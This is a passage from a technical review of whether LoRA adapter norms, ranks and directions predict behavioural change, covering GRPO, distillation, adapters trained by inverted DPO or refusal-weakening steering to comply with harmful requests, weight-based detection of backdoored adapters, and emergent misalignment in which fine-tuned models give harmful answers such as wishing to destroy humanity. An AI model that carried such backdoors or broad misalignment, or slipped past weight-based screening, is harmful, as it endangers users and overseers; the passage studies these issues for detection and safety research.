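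The norms are similar because Sehanobish and Lovering raised α for the small subsets. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the subset of 10,000 trained entries has a scaling factor of 32, while full LoRA has 20.6 million entries in B and a scaling factor of 1. If every entry moved equally far, the ratio of the two norms would be 3,200 to about 4,540.

These are the final results for two of the Qwen2.5 models, measured on the text of 100 MATH problems. The mismatch is the share of tokens in either model's top 25 that are not in both:

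| Model | Trained entries | MATH-500 score | KL | Top-25 mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Full LoRA | 41.4% | 0.122 | 0.142 |
| 1.5B | Selected by average gradient | 43.6% | 0.324 | 0.263 |
| 1.5B | Selected by squared gradient | 42.2% | 0.283 | 0.241 |
| 1.5B | Random | 18.8% | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| 7B | Full LoRA | 74.6% | 0.273 | 0.192 |
| 7B | Selected by average gradient | 74.8% | 0.145 | 0.132 |
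| 7B | Selected by squared gradient | 76.0% | 0.154 | 0.122 |
| 7B | Random | 55.2% | 0.008 | 0.020 |

Before training, the models scored 17.4% and 53.6%, so training the random subsets improved them very little. The KLs are KL(fine-tuned || base) for full LoRA and KL(base || fine-tuned) for the others, so the symmetric mismatch is a safer basis for comparing full LoRA with the subsets. By that measure, training selected entries changed the smaller model more than full LoRA did and the larger model less, although all three methods reached similar scores. Similar gains in skill can evidently come with quite different amounts of change elsewhere in the model's predictions.

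The location of a weight change is also a poor guide to where its effects appear. The selected entries were mostly in the first five layers, but predictions differed most from the base model's in the later layers. Sehanobish and Lovering found this using the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to its intermediate hidden states to show the predictions at each depth. Someone who compared norms layer by layer would therefore look for the effect in the wrong layers.

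### Why random subsets do so little

Sehanobish and Lovering attribute the failure of random subsets to how gradients accumulate. A hundred one-unit steps move a weight 100 units if they all have the same sign, but typically only about 10 if their signs are random. On MATH, gradients from different steps had a cosine similarity of 0.61 to 0.85 under SFT and of −0.03 to 0.04 under GRPO, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Almost any subset therefore receives consistent updates under SFT, and random subsets did nearly as well as selected ones in most SFT tests. Under GRPO, most weights drift back and forth, and only those whose gradients keep the same sign make steady progress.

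This account seems incomplete. In full LoRA adapters trained on MATH, the squared movement of selected entries was only 1.35 to 1.6 times that of random ones, whereas the KLs in the table differ by factors of 18 to 81. The 7-billion-parameter model also fits the account poorly. Its GRPO gradients on GSM8K were fairly consistent, with a cosine similarity of 0.41, yet a random subset raised its score only from 79.3% to 79.6%, while full LoRA reached 87.6%.

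Differences in sensitivity could explain much of the gap. The top 0.05% of entries in B held about 8% to 15% of the gradient's squared length, which is 160 to 300 times their share of the entries, so moving them should affect the output far more than moving others equally far. The selected and random updates have similar norms, but the selected ones lie where F is large in the approximation KL ≈ ½δ′Fδ. The average squared gradient is an estimate of F's diagonal, though it uses the correct tokens instead of tokens sampled from the model. Fisher weighting did no better than the spectral norm in Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison, but it may be more useful here because these updates are small.

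The lower learning rate doesn't seem to explain why random subsets failed under GRPO. Most of the SFT runs used a rate of 0.0002, and the Qwen GRPO runs used 0.000001, but Sehanobish and Lovering also tried GRPO with α as high as 4,096. In the smallest model, this and the longer training roughly made up for the lower learning rate, and random subsets still failed.

Large gradients aren't always a good guide to placement, however. In *When Gradient Importance Lies* (2026), giving higher ranks to layers with larger gradients lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's GSM8K accuracy after GRPO by 4.5 points, compared with equal ranks and the same number of parameters. Success at choosing individual entries doesn't imply success at choosing whole layers.

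### Effective rank under GRPO

Kazakov and Javat's evidence that effective rank doesn't determine performance comes from Qwen3-8B, which they trained by GRPO on hard mathematics problems. They fixed α at 32 and made one pass through the data. Accuracy stayed between 73.1% and 79.3% for LoRA ranks up to 64, then fell to 4.7% at rank 128. The effective ranks of successful and failed runs overlapped:

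| LoRA rank | Batch size | Effective rank | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64 | 4.7 | 78.1% |
| 64 | 64 | 13.8 | 73.1% |
| 64 | 128 | 10.3 | 8.7% |
| 64 | 256 | 8.9 | 6.0% |
| 256 | 64 | 18.0 | 2.3% |

No cutoff in effective rank separates the adapters that worked from those that failed, since failures occurred at 8.9, 10.3 and 18.0 and successes at 4.7 and 13.8. A low score also doesn't show that an adapter changed the model much. At a batch size of 256, the high-rank runs scored near the bottom throughout training, so they may never have learned the task. Kazakov and Javat didn't measure KL, which would have distinguished an adapter that did nothing from one that wrecked the model.

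Effective rank also changes differently under GRPO and SFT. Liu and colleagues trained eight Llama and Qwen models with rank-16 adapters at four learning rates. Under GRPO, effective rank fell during training at every rate. Under SFT, it fell at the lowest and highest rates, but at the two middle rates, 0.00005 and 0.0005, it began to rise after about 25 steps. Two adapters with the same effective rank could therefore be at very different stages of training.

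To find the cause, they changed SFT into GRPO one component at a time. Training on the model's own correct answers gave the same pattern as SFT. Subtracting the group's average reward, so that wrong answers get negative weight, gave the GRPO pattern even without fresh samples. They argue that the subtraction largely cancels the part of the gradient that all answers to a prompt share. This would also help explain why Sehanobish and Lovering found so little agreement between GRPO gradients at successive steps.

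### Distilling facts and skills

Distillation allows a more controlled comparison of norms, because researchers can change what the teacher knows while keeping the student and training settings the same. Tang and Yang did this with invented facts and an invented skill. The facts are random tables that map two digits to a third, so a model can only memorise them. The skill is combining table lookups in a branching order, whereas the student has learned to do them only in sequence.

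One teacher had learned five tables that the student had not, another had the branching skill, and a third was an exact copy of the student, so the student had nothing to learn from it. In on-policy distillation, the student generates an answer and learns to match the teacher's probabilities at each token. Tang and Yang also tried training on the teacher's answers, and compared forward KL, KL(teacher || student), with reverse KL. All the students started from the same weights as their teachers and trained new rank-16 adapters at a learning rate of 0.000003.

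Here, accuracy is the share of correct answers about the new tables or on unseen branching problems:

| Model | Taught | Text written by | KL | Norm | Effective rank | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Facts | Student | Reverse | 2.01 | 2.4 | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Facts | Student | Forward | 2.64 | 2.5 | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | Facts | Teacher | Forward | 2.86 | 2.5 | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | Skill | Student | Reverse | 1.27 | 3.3 | 76.8% |
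| Qwen3-4B | Skill | Student | Forward | 1.55 | 2.7 | 76.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Facts | Student | Reverse | 1.33 | 3.9 | 33.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Facts | Student | Forward | 1.49 | 3.6 | 94.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Facts | Teacher | Forward | 1.52 | 3.6 | 93.0% |

Reverse KL teaches facts badly because it weights errors by the student's probabilities. It barely corrects a student that gives the right digit almost no probability, whereas forward KL penalises that student heavily. The adapter norm only weakly reflects this difference. In Gemma, switching from reverse to forward KL on the student's text nearly tripled accuracy but raised the norm by only 12%.

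In these comparisons, a larger adapter norm accompanied less learning, both between the two kinds of teaching and between models. When Qwen was trained with reverse KL on its own text, its update had a larger norm after it learned a few facts than after it learned most of the branching skill. Gemma learned nearly all the facts with a norm of 1.49, while Qwen learned about half of them with a norm of 2.64.

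Norm was a somewhat better predictor among runs with the same model and teacher. For the branching skill, Tang and Yang measured the student's loss on correct worked answers, in bits per answer. Gemma's four runs had norms of 1.13, 1.27, 1.45 and 1.60, with losses of 25.7, 28.1, 17.4 and 13.7 bits. Qwen's had norms of 1.27, 1.42, 1.52 and 1.55, with losses of 1.8, 2.4, 2.1 and 1.2 bits. The largest update gave the lowest loss in both models, but the Spearman correlations between norm and loss are only −0.8 for Gemma and −0.4 for Qwen, each from four runs. These losses measure learning, and Tang and Yang didn't report how far each student's predictions had moved from its own starting point.

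The students of the identical teacher serve as a baseline because they learned almost nothing. Their adapters had norms of 0.30 and 0.32 in Qwen, about a quarter of the smallest norm among students of the other teachers. The gap was slightly wider in Gemma and in a third model, OLMo3-7B. Norm can therefore separate real training from almost none if the model and settings are the same.

Effective rank showed the opposite pattern, at 10.2 to 12.7 for the identical teacher's students and 2.0 to 4.0 for all the others. The identical teacher's students start with the same predictions as their teacher, so training has little to correct, and the updates are probably mostly numerical noise that Adam has enlarged into full-sized steps. Noise spreads over many directions, so using high effective rank to predict a large behavioural change would rank these adapters first, even though they barely change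 behaviour.

The directions of the updates distinguished facts from skills much more clearly than either number. Under matched training conditions, the fact and skill updates had a cosine similarity of at most 0.046 in all three models, while updates that taught the same skill with reverse and forward KL had a similarity of 0.64 to 0.82. In Qwen, the fact updates were largest in the final layers, and the skill updates were concentrated in the early and middle ones. Gemma's norms ranged from 1.33 to 1.52 for facts and from 1.13 to 1.60 for the skill, so an adapter with a norm of 1.45 could have learned either.

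## A comparison of 38 adapters by spectrum and harmful compliance

Paul measured the weights of 38 LoRA adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and tested most of them for compliance with harmful requests, whereas the experiments on forgetting, reinforcement learning and distillation measured skills or changes in the model's probabilities. Paul mainly wanted to find out whether an adapter's weights reveal the aim of its training. This extends work in *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) on monitoring activations along the top singular vectors of a weight change. Paul wrote down the hypotheses and criteria for success in advance, but the result most relevant to norm and the size of a behavioural shift came from an exploratory analysis.

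### The adapters and their features

Most of the altered adapters were trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model. Paul used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset with separate human preferences for harmlessness and helpfulness, and swapped the two answers in each pair. Training on the swapped pairs favours harmful answers in the harmlessness data and unhelpful answers in the helpfulness data.

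Ten other adapters were made without training. Paul based them on activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its hidden states. Paul derived the vectors by contrasting the model's activations on different prompts, wrote them into LoRA matrices using the SVD, and multiplied them by a chosen coefficient. Six of these adapters were meant to weaken refusals and four to make the model sycophantic, or too eager to agree with the user.

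| Group | Adapters | Method | Mean ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | SFT on preferred answers | 0.112 |
| Inverted harmlessness | 8 | DPO, 50 to 2,000 steps | 0.266 |
| Inverted helpfulness | 6 | DPO, 50 to 2,000 steps | 0.153 |
| Steering | 10 | Vectors written into the weights | 0.994 (meaningless text) |
| Left over from a pilot | 4 | DPO, mixed settings | Not reported |

All the adapters have rank 8. The DPO runs in the two main groups share a learning rate of 0.00005, a random seed and a training set size of 200 pairs. At eight pairs per step, one pass through the data takes 25 steps, so the longest runs made 80 passes. Paul calculated every norm from BA without the scaling factor, which is 2 here. Omitting it halves the norms of the trained adapters but doesn't change their order.

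Paul computed three kinds of feature for each of the 56 update matrices in an adapter. Magnitude features include the Frobenius norm, the spectral norm and the largest singular values. Shape features include stable rank, effective rank and the entropy of the singular values. Direction features are the cosine similarities between the update's leading output directions and those of an average ordinary adapter. A logistic regression combined the features into a score. It had hundreds of inputs per adapter and was fitted on fewer than 40 adapters.

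### Identifying the training objective

Paul began with a pilot of six DPO adapters, four trained on inverted harmlessness and two on inverted helpfulness. Paul trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart using five of the adapters and tested it on the sixth, leaving out each adapter in turn. The classifier had an AUC of 1.00 with shape features and 0.275 with magnitude features.

An AUC of 0.275 probably means that the magnitude features carried no information, not that larger norms predicted the wrong objective. Leaving out one adapter at a time for testing pushes AUC below 0.5. Suppose there are two helpfulness and four harmlessness adapters, and a classifier that has learned nothing predicts how common each kind is in its training set. If a helpfulness adapter is left out, one of the remaining five is a helpfulness adapter, so the classifier gives the missing adapter a 20% chance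 of being one. If a harmlessness adapter is left out, two of the remaining five are helpfulness adapters, so that chance is 40%. Every helpfulness adapter then scores below every harmlessness adapter, and the AUC is zero.

Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, measured this bias on random data, where logistic regression with the same kind of regularisation as Paul's had a mean AUC of 0.23. In the pilot, features from the query matrices alone gave an AUC of 0.00. Paul interprets this as an inverted signal, but the same bias could also explain it.

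The bias makes the perfect score for shape features more impressive, but six adapters are still very few, and a random ordering would put both helpfulness adapters on top one time in 15. The AUC of 0.275 is probably an average of several tests. Four adapters of one kind and two of the other make eight pairs, so a single AUC would be a multiple of one-eighth, or of one-sixteenth if there are ties, and 0.275 is neither.

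In the main study, the classifier perfectly separated ordinary, inverted-harmlessness, inverted-helpfulness and refusal-steering adapters in all six pairings. The coefficients for direction features were about 10 times as large as those for shape features and 30 times as large as those for magnitude features. But coefficients are comparable only if the features are on the same scale, and Paul's description of the method doesn't mention rescaling them. A cosine can't exceed 1, while an effective rank can reach 8 here, so the cosine may need a larger coefficient to have the same influence.

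Better evidence for direction comes from a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Paul treated each DPO adapter's whole update as a point with about 352 million coordinates. The first component accounted for 20.6% of the variance and separated the two objectives perfectly, but had almost no correlation with the number of training steps (−0.06). The second had a correlation of 0.59 with steps and barely separated the objectives (AUC 0.55). In this set of adapters, the training objective and the number of steps were therefore associated with different directions in weight space.

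For this analysis, Paul reports 14 DPO adapters in the methods section but 18 in the results section. The four adapters left over from the pilot would account for the difference, and the published p-values fit 18. But Paul says that these four don't fit the main categories and that the primary analyses exclude them. If this analysis included them, the adapters differed in more than their preference data.

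The test sets were also tiny. Paul concludes that the query matrices show that something changed and the value matrices show what changed, because the query features alone gave an AUC of 0.50 for telling the two DPO objectives apart and the value features gave 0.83. This test used five adapters, three trained with one objective and two with the other. That makes six pairs, of which the query features ordered three correctly and the value features five. A difference of two pairs is weak evidence that the query and value matrices play different roles.

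The test adapters were also fairly similar to the training ones. DPO runs with the same objective, seed and settings probably follow nearly the same path and differ mainly in how far they go. A classifier trained on the 600-step and 2,000-step adapters should therefore recognise the 1,000-step one easily. Adapters from unrelated developers would be a much harder test.

### Objective, method or subject matter

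All the ordinary adapters came from SFT and all the trained harmful ones from DPO, so even a perfect classifier might have been detecting the training method rather than a harmful aim. Paul didn't train any adapters by DPO on the preferences in their normal order, which would have helped distinguish these explanations.

The training method can affect both the shape and the direction of an update. Liu and colleagues found that GRPO affected the effective rank of LoRA updates and, at low learning rates, rotated their singular vectors much faster than SFT did. They didn't study DPO, but *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* did, with full fine-tuning of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Stable rank, as a share of its maximum, averaged 0.097 after SFT and 0.053 after DPO. When the experimenter swapped half of the preference labels at random, so that they carried no information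 about preferences, the DPO figure barely changed, at 0.055, and the directions of the update stayed the same.

This suggests that Paul's classifier may have told the two DPO groups apart by the subject matter of their training text rather than by which answers the training favoured, since harmlessness pairs and helpfulness pairs contain different prompts and answers. Random swapping isn't the same as full inversion, and the result comes from one small model with fairly weak preference training, but it is still a good reason to want a control with normal preferences.

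A much larger study of a related problem also found norm to be a poor guide to what an adapter does. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, looked for adapters with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. For each of three models, they calibrated a detector on 400 ordinary and 100 backdoored adapters and tested it on 50 of each. The table gives the AUC of each measure used alone on the calibration adapters, averaged over the four kinds of attention matrix:

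| Measure | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | 0.606 | 0.597 | 0.570 |
| Largest singular value | 0.639 | 0.651 | 0.619 |
| Largest singular value's share of the total | 0.832 | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| Entropy of the singular values | 0.820 | 0.748 | 0.823 |
| Kurtosis of the entries | 0.831 | 0.979 | 0.786 |

Kurtosis is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest. A detector that combined all five measures for each matrix classified every test adapter correctly in all three models. The ordinary adapters covered several tasks, including mathematics and question answering, so this is stronger evidence than Paul's that the shape of an update can reveal its type. But the backdoors in the test set used the same two triggers as those in the calibration set, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assumed that the attacker wasn't trying to evade the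 detector.

They also found that the base model affected an adapter's spectral features more than a backdoor did. The detector therefore needs a new set of labelled adapters for each model family. Paul's thresholds come from a single 3-billion-parameter model, so they would probably need recalibrating for each family too.

Neither classifier measures the size of a behavioural change. The backdoor study did find a hint that the directions reflect a backdoor's strength. It checked which words the strongest output direction of one Llama matrix favoured. When 1% of the training examples carried the backdoor, its output word "HACKED" rarely appeared among the top 20. At 5%, a form of the word typically ranked about fifth. However, this relates the weights to the share of backdoored examples, not to how often the backdoor worked.

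### Norm and harmful compliance

Paul took the harmful requests in HEx-PHI from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), which reported that training on 100 harmful examples restored harmful answers in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Within the inverted-harmlessness group, the Spearman correlation between Frobenius norm and ASR was about 0.99. Taken alone, this is the best result for norm in the experiments so far. Paul suggests a two-stage check in which a classifier first identifies the kind of change and the norm is then used to estimate its severity.

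The number of training steps predicted ASR just as well, with a correlation of 0.9856 across six lengths of training. This is exactly the value for six adapters in perfect order apart from one tie:

| Steps | Rank by steps | Rank by norm | Rank by ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 150 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 300 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 600 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 2,000 | 6 | 6 | 5.5 |

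The ASR column is reconstructed from the correlation and from Paul's remark that compliance levelled off between 1,000 and 2,000 steps. Norm rose steadily with the number of steps, so norm and step count rank the adapters in the same order. If the analysis covers the same six adapters, both must have the same Spearman correlation with ASR. Since 0.9856 rounds to 0.99, the two results are almost certainly one result counted twice.

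Norm may therefore have been only a proxy for the number of training steps. Testing norm's own effect would require adapters with different norms after the same number of steps, but every run used the same learning rate, so the experiment has no such pair.

The norm could still help someone who downloads an adapter estimate how long it was trained, but only if they knew the learning rate and the other settings that affect the norm, and had a reference set of adapters trained in the same way. They would have none of these for an adapter of unknown origin.

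The near-perfect correlation also hides the plateau. Between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, the norm kept rising and compliance didn't. One likely cause is that DPO runs out of things to correct. Its gradient on each pair is proportional to

1 / (1 + exp(βg))

where g is how far training has shifted the log-probabilities in favour of the rewarded answer, and β is 0.1 in these runs. The factor starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.007 when g reaches 50. After dozens of passes through 200 pairs, most of the gradients may have been very small. Adam enlarges small gradients, so the weights could have kept moving after the behaviour had mostly stopped changing.

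### The same norms with less harm

The inverted-helpfulness adapters provide a partial test of whether norm relates to ASR more generally. Their mean ASR was only 0.041 above that of the ordinary adapters, compared with 0.154 for the inverted-harmlessness group, although norm grew with training in the same way for both objectives. Adapters with the same norm therefore had quite different levels of harmful compliance, depending on what the training favoured.

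Within this group, the correlation between steps and ASR was 0.37. Paul gives the same figure for norm, which would be expected if norm and steps rank the adapters identically. With only six adapters, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.9, so 0.37 is compatible with either a strong relation or none. Measurement noise makes the adapters' ASR ranking even less reliable, because an ASR of 0.15 on 330 prompts has a standard error of about 0.02, half of the group's average rise.

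Paul attributes the low correlation to the choice of test, and norm might well have correlated with a suitable measure of unhelpfulness. But then anyone using norm to estimate harm would need to know which behaviour the training had changed to interpret it.

An earlier proof of concept gives more direct evidence against using norm across groups. It compared three ordinary adapters with four trained by DPO on inverted harmlessness for 50 to 600 steps. For the adapter trained for 600 steps, the Frobenius norm, stable rank and effective rank, averaged over the whole adapter, were all within 4% of the ordinary adapters' means. Checking for unusual averages would therefore have missed it, but a classifier could still identify it from the pattern across individual layers.

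Paul says that behaviour had diverged most at that point, but the only behavioural test in the proof of concept measured sycophancy, and it ranked the two groups the wrong way round in 11 of 12 pairs. The main study provides better evidence of harm, since ASR rose with training length up to about 1,000 steps. Paul doesn't report the correlation between norm and ASR across ordinary and altered adapters together, which someone screening downloads would need. That correlation could be low if norms in the main study followed the same pattern as in the proof of concept.

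The correlation of 0.72 across 24 adapters doesn't fill this gap, because it uses the classifier's score, which was almost a yes-or-no label (near 0.001 for ordinary adapters and near 0.999 for DPO adapters). Paul also trained the classifier on 23 adapters and kept 11 for testing. Unless the scores came from separate classifiers, at least 13 of the 24 adapters were in the classifier's training data.

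### Steering adapters and the judge

Paul also tested whether a classifier trained on DPO and ordinary adapters would classify the steering adapters as altered. The classifier gave every steering adapter a lower score than every DPO adapter, so the AUC was 0.00. Paul concludes that the two methods change the weights in opposite ways and that a detector trained on DPO would classify steering adapters as safe.

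A steering adapter has essentially one direction per matrix, so its stable rank is close to 1 whatever the coefficient, whereas DPO builds up an update in several directions. But steering adapters can score below DPO adapters and still be distinguishable from ordinary ones. If ordinary adapters scored 0.001, steering adapters 0.5 and DPO adapters 0.999, the AUC against DPO would be zero, yet a lower threshold would flag every steering adapter. The relevant comparison for screening is therefore between steering adapters and ordinary ones.

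The steering adapters also didn't work. The model repeated tokens meaninglessly at every coefficient Paul tried, so the failed transfer may reflect broken adapters more than steering. The failure is still a useful warning that a classifier can fail on a method absent from its training set. The adapters' norms grew in proportion to the coefficient, but the output was already meaningless at the lowest one, so these adapters can't show whether norm predicts harm either.

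The six refusal-steering adapters broke the model, and the judge, Llama-Guard-3-1B, mistook its output for harmful answers. Including these adapters would have raised the correlation between the classifier's score and ASR from 0.72 to 0.84. Paul was right to leave them out, since a correlation with ASR can easily improve when an adapter has only broken the model.

Paul had planned to use the 8-billion-parameter version of the judge but used the 1-billion-parameter version. Meta's model card for the smaller version, *Llama Guard 3 1B*, recommends the larger one where possible and gives false-positive rates in English of 9.0% for the smaller and 4.0% for the larger. If the smaller judge's rate was similar on HEx-PHI, false positives could account for most of the ordinary adapters' ASR of 0.112. This matters less for comparisons between groups, since the same judge scored them all. With GPT-4o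 as the judge on a sample of the prompts, harmful answers also rose clearly for inverted harmlessness (0.113) and slightly for inverted helpfulness (0.028).

The smaller judge missed some harmful answers too. Three of its errors were of a kind seen only with the 2,000-step inverted-harmlessness adapter. In two, the model refused the request and then offered related help towards the same goal, and in the third it partly complied. If such answers become more common with longer training, the plateau in ASR may be partly due to the judge missing them, though three cases are too few to tell.

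## Norm, rank and direction in emergent misalignment

Paul trained adapters to prefer harmful answers and then tested them with harmful requests. Emergent misalignment is harder to predict from any weight measure, because the behaviour that changes can have little to do with the training data. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, after training models on 6,000 coding answers with security flaws that the answers didn't mention. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including misogynistic remarks and wishes to destroy humanity. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that GPT-4o did this in about 20% of its answers to eight selected questions, but in only 6% of its answers to 48 questions fixed in advance.

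Another model, the judge, usually scores each answer out of 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that rescoring the same answers with a different judge or threshold can change the misalignment rate substantially, so small differences between studies mean little.

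### Narrow and general solutions

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated why models trained on bad medical advice usually become misaligned on other topics too. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

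Mixing good advice on other subjects into the training data didn't produce a model that gave bad advice only about medicine. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. With one bad example for every 12 good ones, the broad misalignment disappeared, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

A KL penalty, which Soligo and colleagues used during training to penalise divergence from the original model on questions from other domains, worked better. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. They trained a narrow and a general version of each of three kinds of update: a steering vector (5,120 numbers added to the hidden state), a rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter. All acted on layer 24 of the model's 48.

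To compare efficiency, they multiplied each finished update by a range of constants and measured the loss on the medical training data at each resulting norm. Rescaling keeps the direction fixed, so the result doesn't depend on how far each training run went. The general solutions usually reached their lowest loss at a smaller norm than the narrow ones, and in all three pairs that loss was lower than the narrow solution's.

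To compare stability, they replaced each trained vector or matrix x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

where y is random noise perpendicular to x. If y is as long as x, the norm stays the same while the direction changes. At ε = 0.6, for example, the original component shrinks to 80% of its length. The narrow solutions' loss rose more at every noise level. When Soligo and colleagues removed the KL penalty from a narrow solution and carried on training, it turned into the general one.

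A broad change can need a smaller norm than a narrow one. Suppose medical prompts give a layer the input (1, 0.5), all other prompts give (1, 0), and training has to raise the score of bad advice by 2 on medical prompts. The update (2, 0) does this with a norm of 2, but it also raises the score by 2 on every other prompt. The update (0, 4) doesn't change the score on other prompts, but it has a norm of 4. The broad update is smaller because the input component that all prompts share is larger than the one that marks a prompt as medical.

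Comparing the norms of a narrow and a general adapter could therefore rank them in the wrong order. The general solutions' KL divergence from the original model was about twice that of the narrow ones, on both medical and general questions. In a 2025 talk, Soligo and colleagues added that, at a given norm, the general solution changes predictions of pretraining text more. They acknowledged that these measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they hadn't tested whether the measures predict how a model will generalise. The narrow and general updates they compared in detail acted on only one layer, but they got similar results with adapters on every layer.

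Norm still matters once the direction is fixed. Some models trained with a weaker KL penalty showed no misalignment on the general questions until Soligo and colleagues scaled up the update, which made them broadly misaligned. An adapter can therefore pass a behavioural test at its normal scaling factor and fail at a higher one.

### Why the general solution has a lower loss

Surprisingly, a generally harmful model fits medical data better than one that is harmful only about medicine. When readers asked about this, one of the researchers suggested that a narrow model has to distinguish medical questions from others, and that its mistakes add a lot to the loss. Training loss is a negative log-probability, so confident errors raise it sharply. For example, a general model that always gave the target answer a probability of 90% would have an average loss of 0.11. A narrow model that gave it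 99% on 19 questions out of 20, but 1% on the one it failed to classify as medical, would have an average loss of 0.24.

One reader objected that language models are very good at recognising medical questions. Another participant replied that even slight uncertainty would put the narrow model, which gives bad advice only on medical questions, at a disadvantage. A question about jaw pain could be medical or dental, and if the narrow model assigns a 95% probability to its being medical, it will still put some probability on good advice, whereas a model that always gives bad advice won't. Both versions of the explanation predict that the narrow model's loss should be highest on questions that are only marginally medical, but the researchers had not tested this at the time.

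Another reader thought the result needed no special explanation, because adding a second goal to training normally makes a model worse at the first. This is a serious objection to the comparison of losses, since only the narrow models were trained with a KL penalty. It explains less well why noise damaged the narrow solutions faster.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for better-aligned solutions without using a penalty in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct adapters on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. No schedule gave clearly better alignment at a similar or lower training loss. Across most of their models and datasets, misalignment grew as training loss fell. As with forgetting, a correlation between norm and misalignment could therefore just reflect the amount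 of training.

### Misalignment at different ranks

*Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (Cundy, 2025), from FAR.AI, tested whether an adapter's rank affects how far misalignment spreads. The hypothesis was that a low-rank adapter can't build many new features for writing insecure code, so it amplifies a malicious persona that the model already has. Misalignment should then peak at an intermediate rank, because a very low rank leaves too little capacity to learn anything, while a very high rank lets the model learn to write insecure code without becoming broadly misaligned.

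Cundy trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on insecure code at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three random seeds each. Loss on unseen insecure code fell steadily as rank rose. Average misalignment was low at the smallest ranks, peaked near rank 50 and then fell, as predicted.

The evidence for the peak is weak, however. Only about 2% of answers were misaligned, and most of the effect came from two questions, one about the model's wish and one about how to make a quick buck. Other questions showed different patterns, and some misalignment remained at high ranks. Models with a lower loss also formatted more of their answers as code, which the judge tended to mark as incoherent. This could have hidden misalignment at high ranks. To save memory, Cundy compressed the base model to 4 bits for ranks above 192, so those runs differed from the others in compression as well as rank.

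Cundy didn't report norms, and the norm may have varied much less than the rank. The original recipe used rsLoRA with α = 64, which gives a scaling factor of 45 at rank 2 and 2.8 at rank 512. If Cundy kept that setting and every entry of B moved equally far, the smaller scaling factor at higher ranks would cancel the effect of the extra directions, and the Frobenius norm would be about the same at every rank.

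A later sweep over rank showed a different pattern. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained the general-purpose version of the same 32-billion-parameter model on the same insecure code. Misaligned answers were most common at rank 1, at 10.4%, and fell to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. The higher-rank models also wrote more code and less prose, but the rate fell among prose answers too, from 15.8% to 3.1%. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions stayed at or below about 2% at every rank.

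In both sweeps, misalignment from insecure code falls at high ranks in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but the two accounts conflict at low ranks. Cundy's explanation predicts little misalignment at rank 1, where Drake and Eberstadt found the most. An adapter's configured rank, such as 8 or 64, is therefore a poor predictor of its misalignment, even when the base model and dataset are known.

Full fine-tuning on the insecure code produced almost no broad misalignment (0.3%) in Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, although it changed the model's hidden states more than the rank-1 adapter did. The average change in the hidden state had a length of about 154 under full fine-tuning and 88 at rank 1. The direction of the change also differed. Drake and Eberstadt estimated a "persona" direction by subtracting the average hidden state on aligned answers from the average on misaligned ones. The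 cosine similarity between this direction and the change was 0.17 at rank 1, 0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 under full fine-tuning.

The result depended on the data as well as the method. When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned a model on bad medical advice, about 22% of its answers were misaligned.

To test whether the size of the update explained why full fine-tuning on code stayed narrow, they also repeated the training with a penalty on the squared distance from the original weights, at three strengths. The strongest penalty cut the rate of insecure code from 9.9% to zero, so it restricted what the model learned. Broad misalignment stayed near zero, at 0.1% without the penalty and 0.6% to 1.1% with it. Shrinking an update evidently doesn't force a model into the general solution. Because there was almost no misalignment without the penalty, the experiment couldn't show whether a smaller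 norm would have reduced it.

### Learning the task before becoming misaligned

Schreiber and Goldstein tracked misalignment during training in GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained the open models on secure or insecure code with rank-32 adapters, and had a judge score sentence completions for alignment from 0 to 10. A model counted as emergently misaligned if its insecure-code version scored significantly worse than its secure-code version. Only two of the 12 open models did so with both random seeds, and both had more than 200 billion parameters.

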